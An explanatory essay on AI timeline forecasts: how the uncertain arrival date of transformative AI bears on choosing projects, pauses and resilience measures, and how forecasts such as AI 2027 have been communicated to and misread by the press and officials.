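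Ord thinks his five-year book project has a one-in-five chance of coming too late, so its expected value is 80% of what it would be if AI were certain to come later. He points out that long projects have another drawback, because direct work on AI safety and governance may do unusually much good now, while those fields are more neglected than they will be later. In some cases he thinks this matters more than the chance of finishing too late. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain their best option about half the time once they account for AI timelines.

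The 80% figure depends heavily on Ord's own distribution. A five-year book would keep only 57% of its value in the six-year example, and it might keep well under half on the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues, assuming that Top-Expert-Dominating AI transforms the world soon after it arrives. But Ord also observes that a person's best option is often several times better than the next. A project that keeps 30% of its value still beats a quick one if it was originally four times as good, though probably fewer people are in that position than his "half the time" suggests.

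### How much more does early work count?

People who recommend concentrating on short timelines usually argue that few others are working on early arrival and that the risk of AI taking over would be higher if it arrived early. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, accepts both points but argues that they leave out how good the future would be without a takeover. The benefit of preventing a takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of that future, which might also depend on when AI arrives.

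The note compares futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Two contributors estimated the chance of a near-best future in each, assuming that AI doesn't take over. A near-best future requires the world to avoid an extreme concentration of power, avoid other catastrophes, put people with good enough values in charge, and let them reflect and trade with one another successfully. For 2027, one contributor gave these four conditions probabilities of 76%, 97%, 57% and 50%, which multiply to 21%. The same contributor's result for 2035 was 27%. The other contributor's results were 4.4% for 2027 and 6.8% for 2035.

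Both therefore thought that preventing a takeover would be worth more in 2035 than in 2027, by 29% and 54% respectively. Fast progress in 2027 would make it easier for a few people to seize power. Both rated 2045 below 2035, mainly because China would be more likely to lead by then, and they expect a Chinese lead to concentrate power more. By these estimates, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

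Applying this adjustment loosely to the two projects makes A harder to justify. A would need a leverage of 2.9 after the adjustment, so work before an early arrival would have to reduce risk by about 3.8 to 4.5 times as much as the same work before a late one. That could be true for a few people with rare skills or access, but it is a lot to assume about a whole field.

Forethought's advice therefore depends on what someone has to offer. Researchers and policymakers who understand the problem and can start at once should probably focus on short timelines, when skilled people will be scarcer than money. Funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035, because new projects can't usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year. Forethought suggests that a movement's resources might grow by 10–25% a year, which would make them two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. For work on improving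 the future rather than preventing a takeover, it tentatively favours timelines of more than ten years, because such work only matters if humanity avoids a takeover, which seems more likely if AI arrives late.

The numbers behind this are weak, as the contributors admit. Several of the probabilities are "illegible guesses", and the contributors say they could easily have ranked 2027 first with a slightly different model or on a different day. They initially expected the longest timelines to have the best futures. The 29% and 54% figures should not be treated as measurements, but the structure of the argument is sound. Anyone who claims a large multiplier for early work should say what they assume about the future that the work would protect.

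### The case for concentrating on the next year or two

Supporters of concentrating on short timelines also argue that it is easier to aim work at a world that resembles today's, since nobody knows which companies or techniques will matter in 2035. They expect preparation for early AI to be more useful if AI comes late than preparation for late AI would be if it comes early. A team that learns to secure model weights in 2027 will still know how to do it in 2032, but a half-finished doctorate may be useless if AI arrives in 2027.

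This second argument can change the choice between A and B. Suppose A also produces a follow-on benefit in year five if AI hasn't arrived by then. Without leverage, that benefit would have to be worth 1.3, more than A's original payoff, for A to match B. With a leverage of 2, it would have to be worth only 0.63. So moderate leverage and a moderate follow-on benefit are enough together, though neither is enough alone.

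Short-term work can also do harm if AI comes late, so its follow-on benefit might be negative. AI companies have long argued that powerful AI is coming soon and that careful developers should therefore be at the frontier. This argument may have made powerful AI come sooner. Gambles that look justified if only two years are left, such as hurried laws or alarming campaigns, can use up goodwill that a slower effort would need.

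In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues concluded that if a Superhuman AI Researcher is coming in 2027, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to align such a system, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

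On 1 December, Lifland set out a plan in which the United States would first pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. He thinks a purely domestic slowdown can't be enough, because making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead.

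Amodei, whose proposals Lifland was answering, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He expects great benefits from advanced AI, believes companies can build it safely, and doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. The two disagree less about when it will arrive than about how long alignment will take. Someone who thinks two more years of alignment work will probably be enough has little reason to want a pause of many years, even if advanced AI is about to arrive.

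A pause complements slow projects because it gives them time to finish. In the two-project example, delaying arrival by one year raises B's expected value from 1.72 to 1.97, and delaying it by three years raises it to 2.59. A's value barely changes, because A was very likely to finish anyway. People who spend 2027 campaigning for a pause and people writing a book for 2031 therefore help each other, provided the pause has some chance of happening.

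*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) criticizes people who give up on government because timelines are short, calling this defeatist and premature. In the week it was written, California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories, and a revised bill in Congress added a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. These are still only proposals, so they are modest evidence that governments can act in time, but they do show that officials can respond to a change in the forecasts within weeks.

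### Would better timelines change the plan?

Some campaigners for a pause think the world already knows enough about timelines to act. They argue that the danger has been too great and too near for years, and that the exact date makes no difference to what governments should do. They consider a strategy fragile if it changes with every forecast. They also complain that people act as though work counts only if it is finished before the median forecast date, so they abandon good projects that would peak in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which usually turn out to be worse.

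The complaint about abandoned projects is fair, and it is stronger for projects that yield benefits before they finish. If B yielded 0.6 at the end of each of its five years, instead of 3 at the end of the fifth, its expected value would rise from 1.72 to 2.29. Even the planner who was certain of year 4 would then value B at 1.8 and prefer it to A.

Defenders of timeline research reply that many choices do depend on the date. It affects whether the current American administration will make the most important decisions, whether philanthropists should spend their money now, whether research on today's models will apply to the ones that matter, and whether a student should finish a degree. Forecasts are also used to persuade people who don't yet take advanced AI seriously, including some in government. Critics doubt that they do this well, because a forecast frightens newcomers and leads them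 to quibble about the date.

The example helps show when more research is worthwhile. Suppose the planner could learn for certain whether AI will arrive before year five. She would switch from B to A in the 39% of cases where it arrives between years one and five, raising her average result by 0.39, or 23%, over choosing B without knowing. She would learn much less from real research. If early work has a leverage of 3, the same knowledge would raise her average result by 1.14, because A and B are then almost level and a wrong choice in either direction loses a lot.

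Most revisions wouldn't change her choice. With no leverage and a sigma of 1, B remains the better project until the median falls below about 2.8 years, so she would still choose B if the median moved from ten years to five, or from five to seven. The November 2026 forecast probably would change her choice, because a 35–65% chance of arrival before 2028 implies a median between roughly 0.7 and 1.6 years if the distribution has the same shape, and A is clearly better in that range.

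Both sides seem partly right. Someone who supports a pause whatever the date can use a better forecast only to persuade others. A funder or student whose options look almost equally good can gain a lot, but only from research that could move the forecast past the point where their choice would change. It would be sensible to work out that point first and ignore revisions that don't cross it.

### Resilience

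Another approach is to look for measures that help regardless of when transformative AI arrives. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will study such measures. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly and so limit how fast its effects arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued for this view earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant.

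Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Enthusiasts expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and sceptics reply that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are an obstacle, but they also ask whether simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators might need to change. Such reforms would bring benefits from today's AI and greater benefits from better AI, so regulators can start without knowing when transformative AI will arrive.

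They treat risks in a similar way. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they favour a broad set of defences rather than relying only on aligning models or keeping them out of the wrong hands. They call resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these defences. Critical infrastructure such as power and water already needs it. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that AI is becoming part of the core functioning of American infrastructure faster than operators can guard against the risks. A utility that depends on AI today has reason to keep a way of working without it, even if transformative AI is decades away.

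Project C shows how this changes the choice. It costs the same as A or B and pays 0.4 at the end of each of the next five years. In one version the payments stop when transformative AI arrives, and in the other they continue.

| Project | Value if AI arrives in the fourth year | Value if AI arrives in the sixth year | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 1.72 |
| C, ending at arrival | 1.2 | 2 | 1.53 |
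| C, continuing after arrival | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If C's benefits stop at arrival, it is a safe choice but not the best one on average. If they continue, it beats both A and B. The case for resilience therefore depends less on the date than on whether the measures would still work after transformative AI arrives, and the disagreement with Lifland and colleagues on this point is deep. Backup systems and better-run hospitals would help a great deal against criminals with AI tools, but much less against a misaligned superintelligence that could outthink the people defending them.

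Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility of AI improving itself seriously, but they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. The team plans to repeat the test as models improve, which is a sensible way to check whether their view still holds.

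The value of institutional reform also depends on the arrival date. Changing how a country tests medicines or protects its power grid can take many years, and in the six-year example, a reform that starts to produce benefits in year six has only a 50% chance of doing so before arrival. The parts of the agenda that work within months, such as rehearsing how to run a hospital without its AI systems, are more likely to be useful on any timeline.

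*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, so that society has "the option to buy time". The signatories say it is hard to predict how much automation will speed up progress, and they also name no year. The option is useful whether transformative AI arrives early or late, but only once the tools exist, and building them takes time.

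### Plans without a predicted year

Scenario planners start from one or more described futures and work out what to do in each. The most detailed recent example is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which the project calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. The year in the title is thus the result of a policy the project favors, not a later forecast from the group behind *AI 2027*.

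According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, an unofficial guide, the two countries first declare their computing infrastructure and pause new training runs. After long negotiations, they resume training under rules that require frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give access to their models, so that each side can see what the other is doing. Each country also places data centres where the other could seize them, which gives it a reason to destroy its own computers if the deal collapses. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which introduces an interview with Kokotajlo, notes that even under this slowdown the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s.

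The plan's choices depend on conditions more than on dates. The project would prefer the main alternative, a complete halt called Plan S, if a deal between the two countries were stable and more capable AI didn't help much with safety research. It prefers Plan A because it thinks even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so and restart the race under worse conditions. A reader can disagree with these judgements without having a view on whether superintelligence would otherwise have come in 2030 or 2034.

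The plan still depends on an assumed date. The argument that China would accept a deal relies on the large American lead that the scenario describes in 2029. If AI takes over research in 2027, as the project now expects, negotiators would have to begin much earlier and with less preparation. The summary criticises the scenario for saying little about the opposite case, in which progress is slower than expected. A single detailed scenario makes it easier to check whether the plan's steps fit together, but it can't show whether the plan would work if AI arrived at a different time.

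Using several scenarios is a partial remedy. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five, ranging from a new AI winter, when progress and investment dry up, to an intelligence explosion. Policymakers are meant to test policies against all five and keep those that hold up. The centre's full narratives run year by year and have several possible endings, to show where an official's decision would make a difference.

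Researchers can also fix the year and ask what the world will look like then. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts about AI and its governance in 2035. Of these experts, 46% expected that a few actors would be able to build frontier AI, and 54% expected that dozens of states and other groups would. More than 80% expected fragmented governance, and only 5% thought that domestic institutions would keep up with AI. More than 70% named a serious accident as the most likely trigger for change.

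A planner can use these answers without knowing when any milestone will arrive. Limits on computing power suit a world with only a few developers, because governments can find and inspect those developers, while resilience matters more in a world with dozens. The experts are so divided that spending everything on either approach would be risky. A plan for responding to a serious accident looks useful in both worlds. But the answers are 350 people's expectations about 2035, so they offer little help to someone who thinks AI may transform the world in 2028.

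Scenarios alone aren't enough to decide how much preparation to devote to each possibility. A planner who considered only arrival in year four and arrival in year six, without probabilities, might well choose the version of C that ends at arrival, because it never falls more than 1 short of the best project, whereas B can fall 1.2 short and A can fall 2 short. But B has a higher expected value than C in the six-year example, because the chance of arrival after year five is above 50%. C is the more cautious choice if she doesn't trust her probabilities, but if they are right, its expected value is about 0.2 lower than B's.

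## How should timelines be told to the public and to officials?

A forecaster with a sensible probability distribution can still give much of the audience the wrong idea of it. *AI 2027*, the scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors published in April 2025, drew more attention than they had expected, and some readers took it as a firm prediction for 2027. Kokotajlo, the lead author, gave less than a 50% chance that AI would be as advanced by the end of that year as the scenario describes.

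### Why the authors chose 2027

When Lifland wrote the first draft of *AI 2027* in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. By publication it had moved to 2028, and Lifland's median was 2031. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says the team could adjust the scenario's computing figures fairly easily, but moving its events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. The team also wanted the scenario to represent Kokotajlo's view rather than a compromise, and the others found 2027 plausible enough. One co-author has since said it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between their views.

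Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging, gave *Introducing AI 2027*, his Astral Codex Ten post, the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He told readers that the team had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because "it would be annoying to change". He suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a 20% chance of things going at least that fast.

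That description suits Lifland's forecast better than Kokotajlo's. Lifland's median was about six years away. If his distribution had the same shape as the six-year example, he would have given a 20% chance by late 2027, which would make the story a fast case for him. With the same shape and a median in mid-2028, Kokotajlo would have given a little over 40% by late 2027, which is not far from an even bet.

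The title made the year more prominent. The team ran a survey to choose the title, and one author's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like". In hindsight, he thought that only one of his top three, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better.

AI 2027 contained several warnings about its uncertainty. Kokotajlo and colleagues described the scenario as "one of many possible futures" and compared their task to predicting how a world war in 2027 would go. In a box at the end of the 2026 section, they explained that their forecast up to that point was much better grounded than the rest, because after that AI's effects on AI research would start to compound. In the story, AI takes a year to go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to beating all humans at all tasks. The team thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks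 to five years. But that range covered only the speed of the change, and a reader could easily miss that the starting date was uncertain too. Lifland says the team wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single one would make them look more confident than they were.

Other statements pointed the opposite way. The authors called the scenario their "best guess" and gave their goal as "predictive accuracy". Kokotajlo told a New York Times columnist that AI agents would be "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". In the same column, which also ran as The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), he dated each milestone, starting with a superhuman coder in early 2027 if current trends held. The lead author had therefore given newspapers something very like the sharp prediction they reported.

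A detailed story is also an awkward way to express probabilities, even when written carefully. Lifland gives the example of a "super crazy" event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely next step will never include it, even though it has a 63% chance of happening at least once in the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027. Lifland and his coauthors tried to include enough surprises to make up for this, knowing that each one was unlikely.

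### The postponed doomsday

At the end of December 2025 the AI Futures Project released its new model, with later dates, and several news outlets reported this as a delay to the end of humanity. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left". Inc wrote that Kokotajlo had "Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", which is wrong even as a summary of the story. In *AI 2027*, AI becomes superintelligent in December 2027, and in one of the two endings it kills most people in 2030.

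The project's model estimates when AI will reach certain abilities, not when people will die. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of the Guardian story, confuses the two in its opening sentence, which says Kokotajlo has rolled back "his timeline for AI doom". It then explains, more accurately, that he expects autonomous coding to take longer. TechCentral.ie reported that the project now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence in 2034.

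The size of the delay depends on which statistics one compares.

| Comparison | April 2025 | Around January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence in the scenario, then in TechCentral.ie's report | December 2027 | 2034 | Six to seven years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About three and a half years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About two and a half years |
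| Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 | One year |

The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, but the change was barely newsworthy, since Kokotajlo's most likely year was only about a year later than his previous one.

In January 2026, AI Futures Project published a correction. It objected to the comparison of different statistics, the confusion of Lifland's settings with Kokotajlo's view, and the implication in The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror that the authors were once confident about 2027. The Washington Post had also compared the earlier most likely year with medians from one of Kokotajlo's tweets. The settings were identified as Lifland's on the model's website, but Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo is simply more prominent.

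The project accepted part of the blame. It called the comparison "wrong, but tricky" because it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently, and it noticed that other readers had been confused too. It had added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the scenario's introduction only in November 2025, more than seven months after publication. It now also changed the model's website to show Kokotajlo's settings by default. These changes were sensible, but in early January a journalist who wanted to compare the same measure in the old and new forecasts would have had to search for the numbers.

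The story of a delay was soon out of date, because by April AI Futures Project had begun moving its dates earlier.

### Was it fair to name an early year?

Critics of *AI 2027* complained that hardly anyone on the project expected events to move as fast as the title implied. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI 2027* could think of only one possible exception, and a reply gave a median for AGI in the second half of 2028. Some readers thought it slightly dishonest to pick the most likely year when the authors' medians were later, and would have preferred 2029 or 2030. Ali Farhadi, who runs the Allen Institute for AI, didn't think the forecast was grounded in scientific evidence, an objection that would apply to any year.

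The other worry is how people will react if the named year passes without transformative AI. In Forethought's essay, Toby Ord remarks that most people hear such a year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that nothing has happened, rather than as the median academics might hope they hear. He expects some of this in 2027, and fears that the public will dismiss the wider community that worries about AI along with the scenario's authors. He blames media outlets for turning an illustrative scenario into a sharp prediction, which seems generous to the authors, given what they wrote about predictive accuracy.

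Defenders compare the scenario to a project plan. Someone who lists the steps of a job may get a total of four months but tell their manager six, because something usually goes wrong. The list is more useful than the six-month estimate to anyone who wants to check the reasoning. As in the two-stage model, a story in which every step goes roughly as expected will tend to finish before the median. Defenders also think people who see a serious danger should warn that it could come early, even if they think the chance of that is below 50%. Alexander hoped the scenario would make a timeline of three to five years feel plausible, or at least get people to say exactly where they disagreed.

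One defender of *AI 2027* argued that its title hardly matters. If AI is obviously transforming the world by the end of 2027, nobody will hold the year against the scenario, and if it isn't, calling the scenario *AI 2029* wouldn't have helped. But a later year would have helped a good deal if AI is plainly powerful by then and the scenario's later events are still a couple of years off.

Lifland thinks the name is partly why readers focused on dates more than the team had expected. He considers this focus good on the whole, because many people came to see that advanced AI could arrive quickly. But the team had also wanted others to write competing scenarios, and he was disappointed by how few good ones appeared.

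A story needs dates, and the most likely year is a defensible choice. One co-author's rule of thumb was that any year from roughly the 15th to the 85th percentile is fine as long as the authors are transparent about it. In the six-year example, that would permit a story set anywhere from 2 to 17 years ahead, a range so wide that the rule relies almost entirely on transparency to avoid misleading readers. The title would have been much less of a problem if the medians had appeared beside it from the start. The forecasts of November 2026 have made 2027 look less far-fetched, but a reader in April 2025 couldn't tell from the title whether the authors gave that year a 20% or a 90% chance.

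### One forecast in six wordings

Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks shows what different wordings keep and lose.

| Wording | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Median | "2030" | A 24% chance of no arrival before January 2037 |
| Two points | "Unlikely (28%) before January 2029, but probable (76%) before January 2037" | How long the tail is |
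| 80% interval | "Between 2027 and sometime after 2050" | A 63% chance of arrival before January 2033 |
| Middle half | "Between late 2028 and late 2036" | The half of the probability outside those dates |
| Term of office | "A 28% chance during this presidential term" | Everything later |
| Verbal term | "Likely before January 2033" | Whether "likely" means 55% or 95% |

Adamczewski recommends giving two dates, each with its probability. Based on his reanalysis of the 2023 survey of AI researchers, he would write that full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably (80%) will be by 2103. If there is room, he would add how much the experts disagree. If there is almost no room, he would write that full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103", and he urges people to use even this short version instead of the median year.

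In the shortest version, "most likely" means 60%, and a reader could easily conclude that experts have ruled out anything before 2048, even though they gave it a 20% chance. The two-point wording avoids this and is only slightly longer.

A term of office is a natural unit for officials, because a probability for that period shows how likely they are to be in charge when transformative AI arrives. But a minister who hears "28%" may decide that it is probably a successor's problem. Adding that the chance is 35% for the next term makes it clearer that the successor will depend on preparations that start now.

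Forecasts can be put more plainly for people who don't think in percentages. Ord has suggested telling them that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI arriving before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. Another suggestion is to give the range that covers the middle half of the distribution, as American universities do with their applicants' test scores. Newspaper readers understand those ranges, though they have probably had more practice with them than with AI forecasts.

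### How people read words, ranges and graphs

Adamczewski did not test his wordings on readers. Psychologists have tested similar formats, but the experiments below concern climate, medicine, weather and buses, not AI timelines.

Readers can misjudge the probability that a word such as "likely" is meant to convey. For *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) showed people in 24 countries sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The panel officially defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought their interpretations closer to the definitions.

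Institutions also define probability terms differently. American intelligence analysts use "likely" for 55–80%. If Lifland and colleagues mean 60% when they call a Superhuman AI Researcher "likely" in 2027, an intelligence analyst would choose the same word, but the IPCC would write "about as likely as not".

A verbal term can also push people towards a decision. In *The directionality of verbal probability expressions*, Teigen and Brun (1999) asked people whether a patient should try a new treatment. About nine in ten recommended it when there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only about a third did when it was "quite uncertain" that it would, although people give the two phrases roughly the same percentage. Similarly, 28% could be described as "unlikely before 2029" or "a real possibility before 2029", and an official who hears the first is more likely to wait. This is a weakness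 of Adamczewski's wording, and a good reason never to drop the numbers from it.

Ranges have a different problem, which is that people picture the probability inside them in widely different ways. *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) found in three studies that some people spread it evenly, while people who are better with numbers tend to imagine something like a bell curve. Neither shape suits a timeline forecast. A reader who hears that there is an 80% chance of arrival between 2027 and 2050, and spreads it evenly, would put the chance of arrival before January 2033 at about 30%, whereas Kokotajlo's figure was 63%.

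Simple graphs reduced the tendency to spread probability evenly, and other research suggests they can also improve decisions. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018), people decided when to catch a bus and were paid according to their choices. Some saw only a predicted arrival time, while others saw the distribution of possible arrival times as 50 dots along a time axis, each representing a 2% chance. With the dots, people's expected payoffs were 97% of the best possible, five percentage points more than with the single time. A cumulative probability curve worked nearly as well, and both worked better than a description in words.

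Bus forecasts are a fairly good model for AI timelines, since both predict when something will arrive. Drawn as 50 dots, Kokotajlo's distribution would have 14 before January 2029 and 12 after January 2037, so a reader could see both tails at a glance. But participants in the bus study made the decision many times and could learn from the results, which nobody can do with transformative AI.

Some forecast graphs mislead readers. *Non-expert interpretations of hurricane forecast uncertainty visualizations* (Ruginski, Boone and colleagues, 2016) compared ways of showing a hurricane's path. People who saw the usual widening cone, which shows uncertainty about where the storm will go, tended to think the storm itself was growing. The narrow confidence band on the 2023 survey's graph could easily be misread in a similar way.

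Research suggests that forecasters who admit so much uncertainty will probably lose only a little of the public's trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of figures. The experiments were about present facts, such as the level of migration, rather than forecasts.

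*Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) bears more directly on what happens when a predicted year passes without transformative AI. Participants decided whether to pay to salt roads before a cold night. Those who got probabilities made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more than those who got only a temperature. When the forecasts became less accurate, people given only a temperature grew reluctant to act on them, and probabilities reduced this reluctance. If the same is true of AI, publishing a distribution now should leave people more willing to act on later forecasts if 2027 passes without transformative AI.

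### A date in a budget speech

Officials often drop a forecast's uncertainty when they repeat it. In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), the president of the European Commission argued for a more flexible EU budget. She recalled that when governments negotiated the current one, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and went on, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

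In November 2025, 73 scientists asked European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to withdraw her statement about AI, in an open letter published by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. The Commission had disclosed that she relied on remarks by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The scientists dismissed these remarks as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" in the letter, which is excerpted in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025). A Commission spokesperson told RTÉ (*Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*) that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the following year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. The spokesperson added that responsible planning means preparing for different scenarios.

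The reply is sound advice, but it is hard to reconcile with "we expect this to happen already next year". The objection also has weak points. That Amodei and the others profit from AI is a reason to look for independent evidence, but it doesn't show that they were wrong, and company leaders' near-term forecasts have since been more accurate than those of most other groups. "Approach human reasoning" is so vague that no evidence could settle whether it happened in 2026. MLex's report on the dispute, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), changed "approach" to "reach", which is a much stronger prediction.

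More than 200 people had signed the letter by the time Shrishak and Birhane (2025) argued, in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, that such remarks do harm. They point out that the Commission also expects, in its AI Continent plan, that the next models will bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They add that the EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years, despite the electricity this will use, and that the Commission's own generative AI project is to receive about €7 million over three years. These are fair things to debate, but they don't obviously depend on the date in the speech, since a government might want more data centres even if it expected human-level AI in 2050.

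She also didn't need the date to make her argument. In the same passage she said it was impossible to know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period, and that 90% of the current budget is allocated in advance. Uncertainty alone is a good reason to keep more money in reserve. She could have told her audience that some company leaders expected human-level AI by 2027, that other specialists expected it in the 2040s, and that the budget had to work in either case. That would have been accurate in May 2025 and a better case for flexibility than a single year.

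### A checklist for stating a timeline

A forecaster, journalist or official can fit the essentials into two or three sentences. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast serves as the example again.

- **Milestone:** Define the event in a clause, such as "AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". "AGI" is too vague without a definition, and "doom" is a different event.
- **Two probabilities:** Give one early date and one late date, each with its number: "28% before January 2029 and 76% before January 2037".
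- **Assumptions:** State whether the forecast allows for a deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues have done so since August 2026.
- **Date of the forecast:** Say when the forecaster made it. Anyone who quotes these figures in December 2026 as Kokotajlo's current view is nearly a year out of date.
- **What changed:** Compare the same statistic for the same milestone, and give the reason. For example: "His median moved from 2028 to December 2030, partly because progress in 2025 was somewhat slower than in his scenario."
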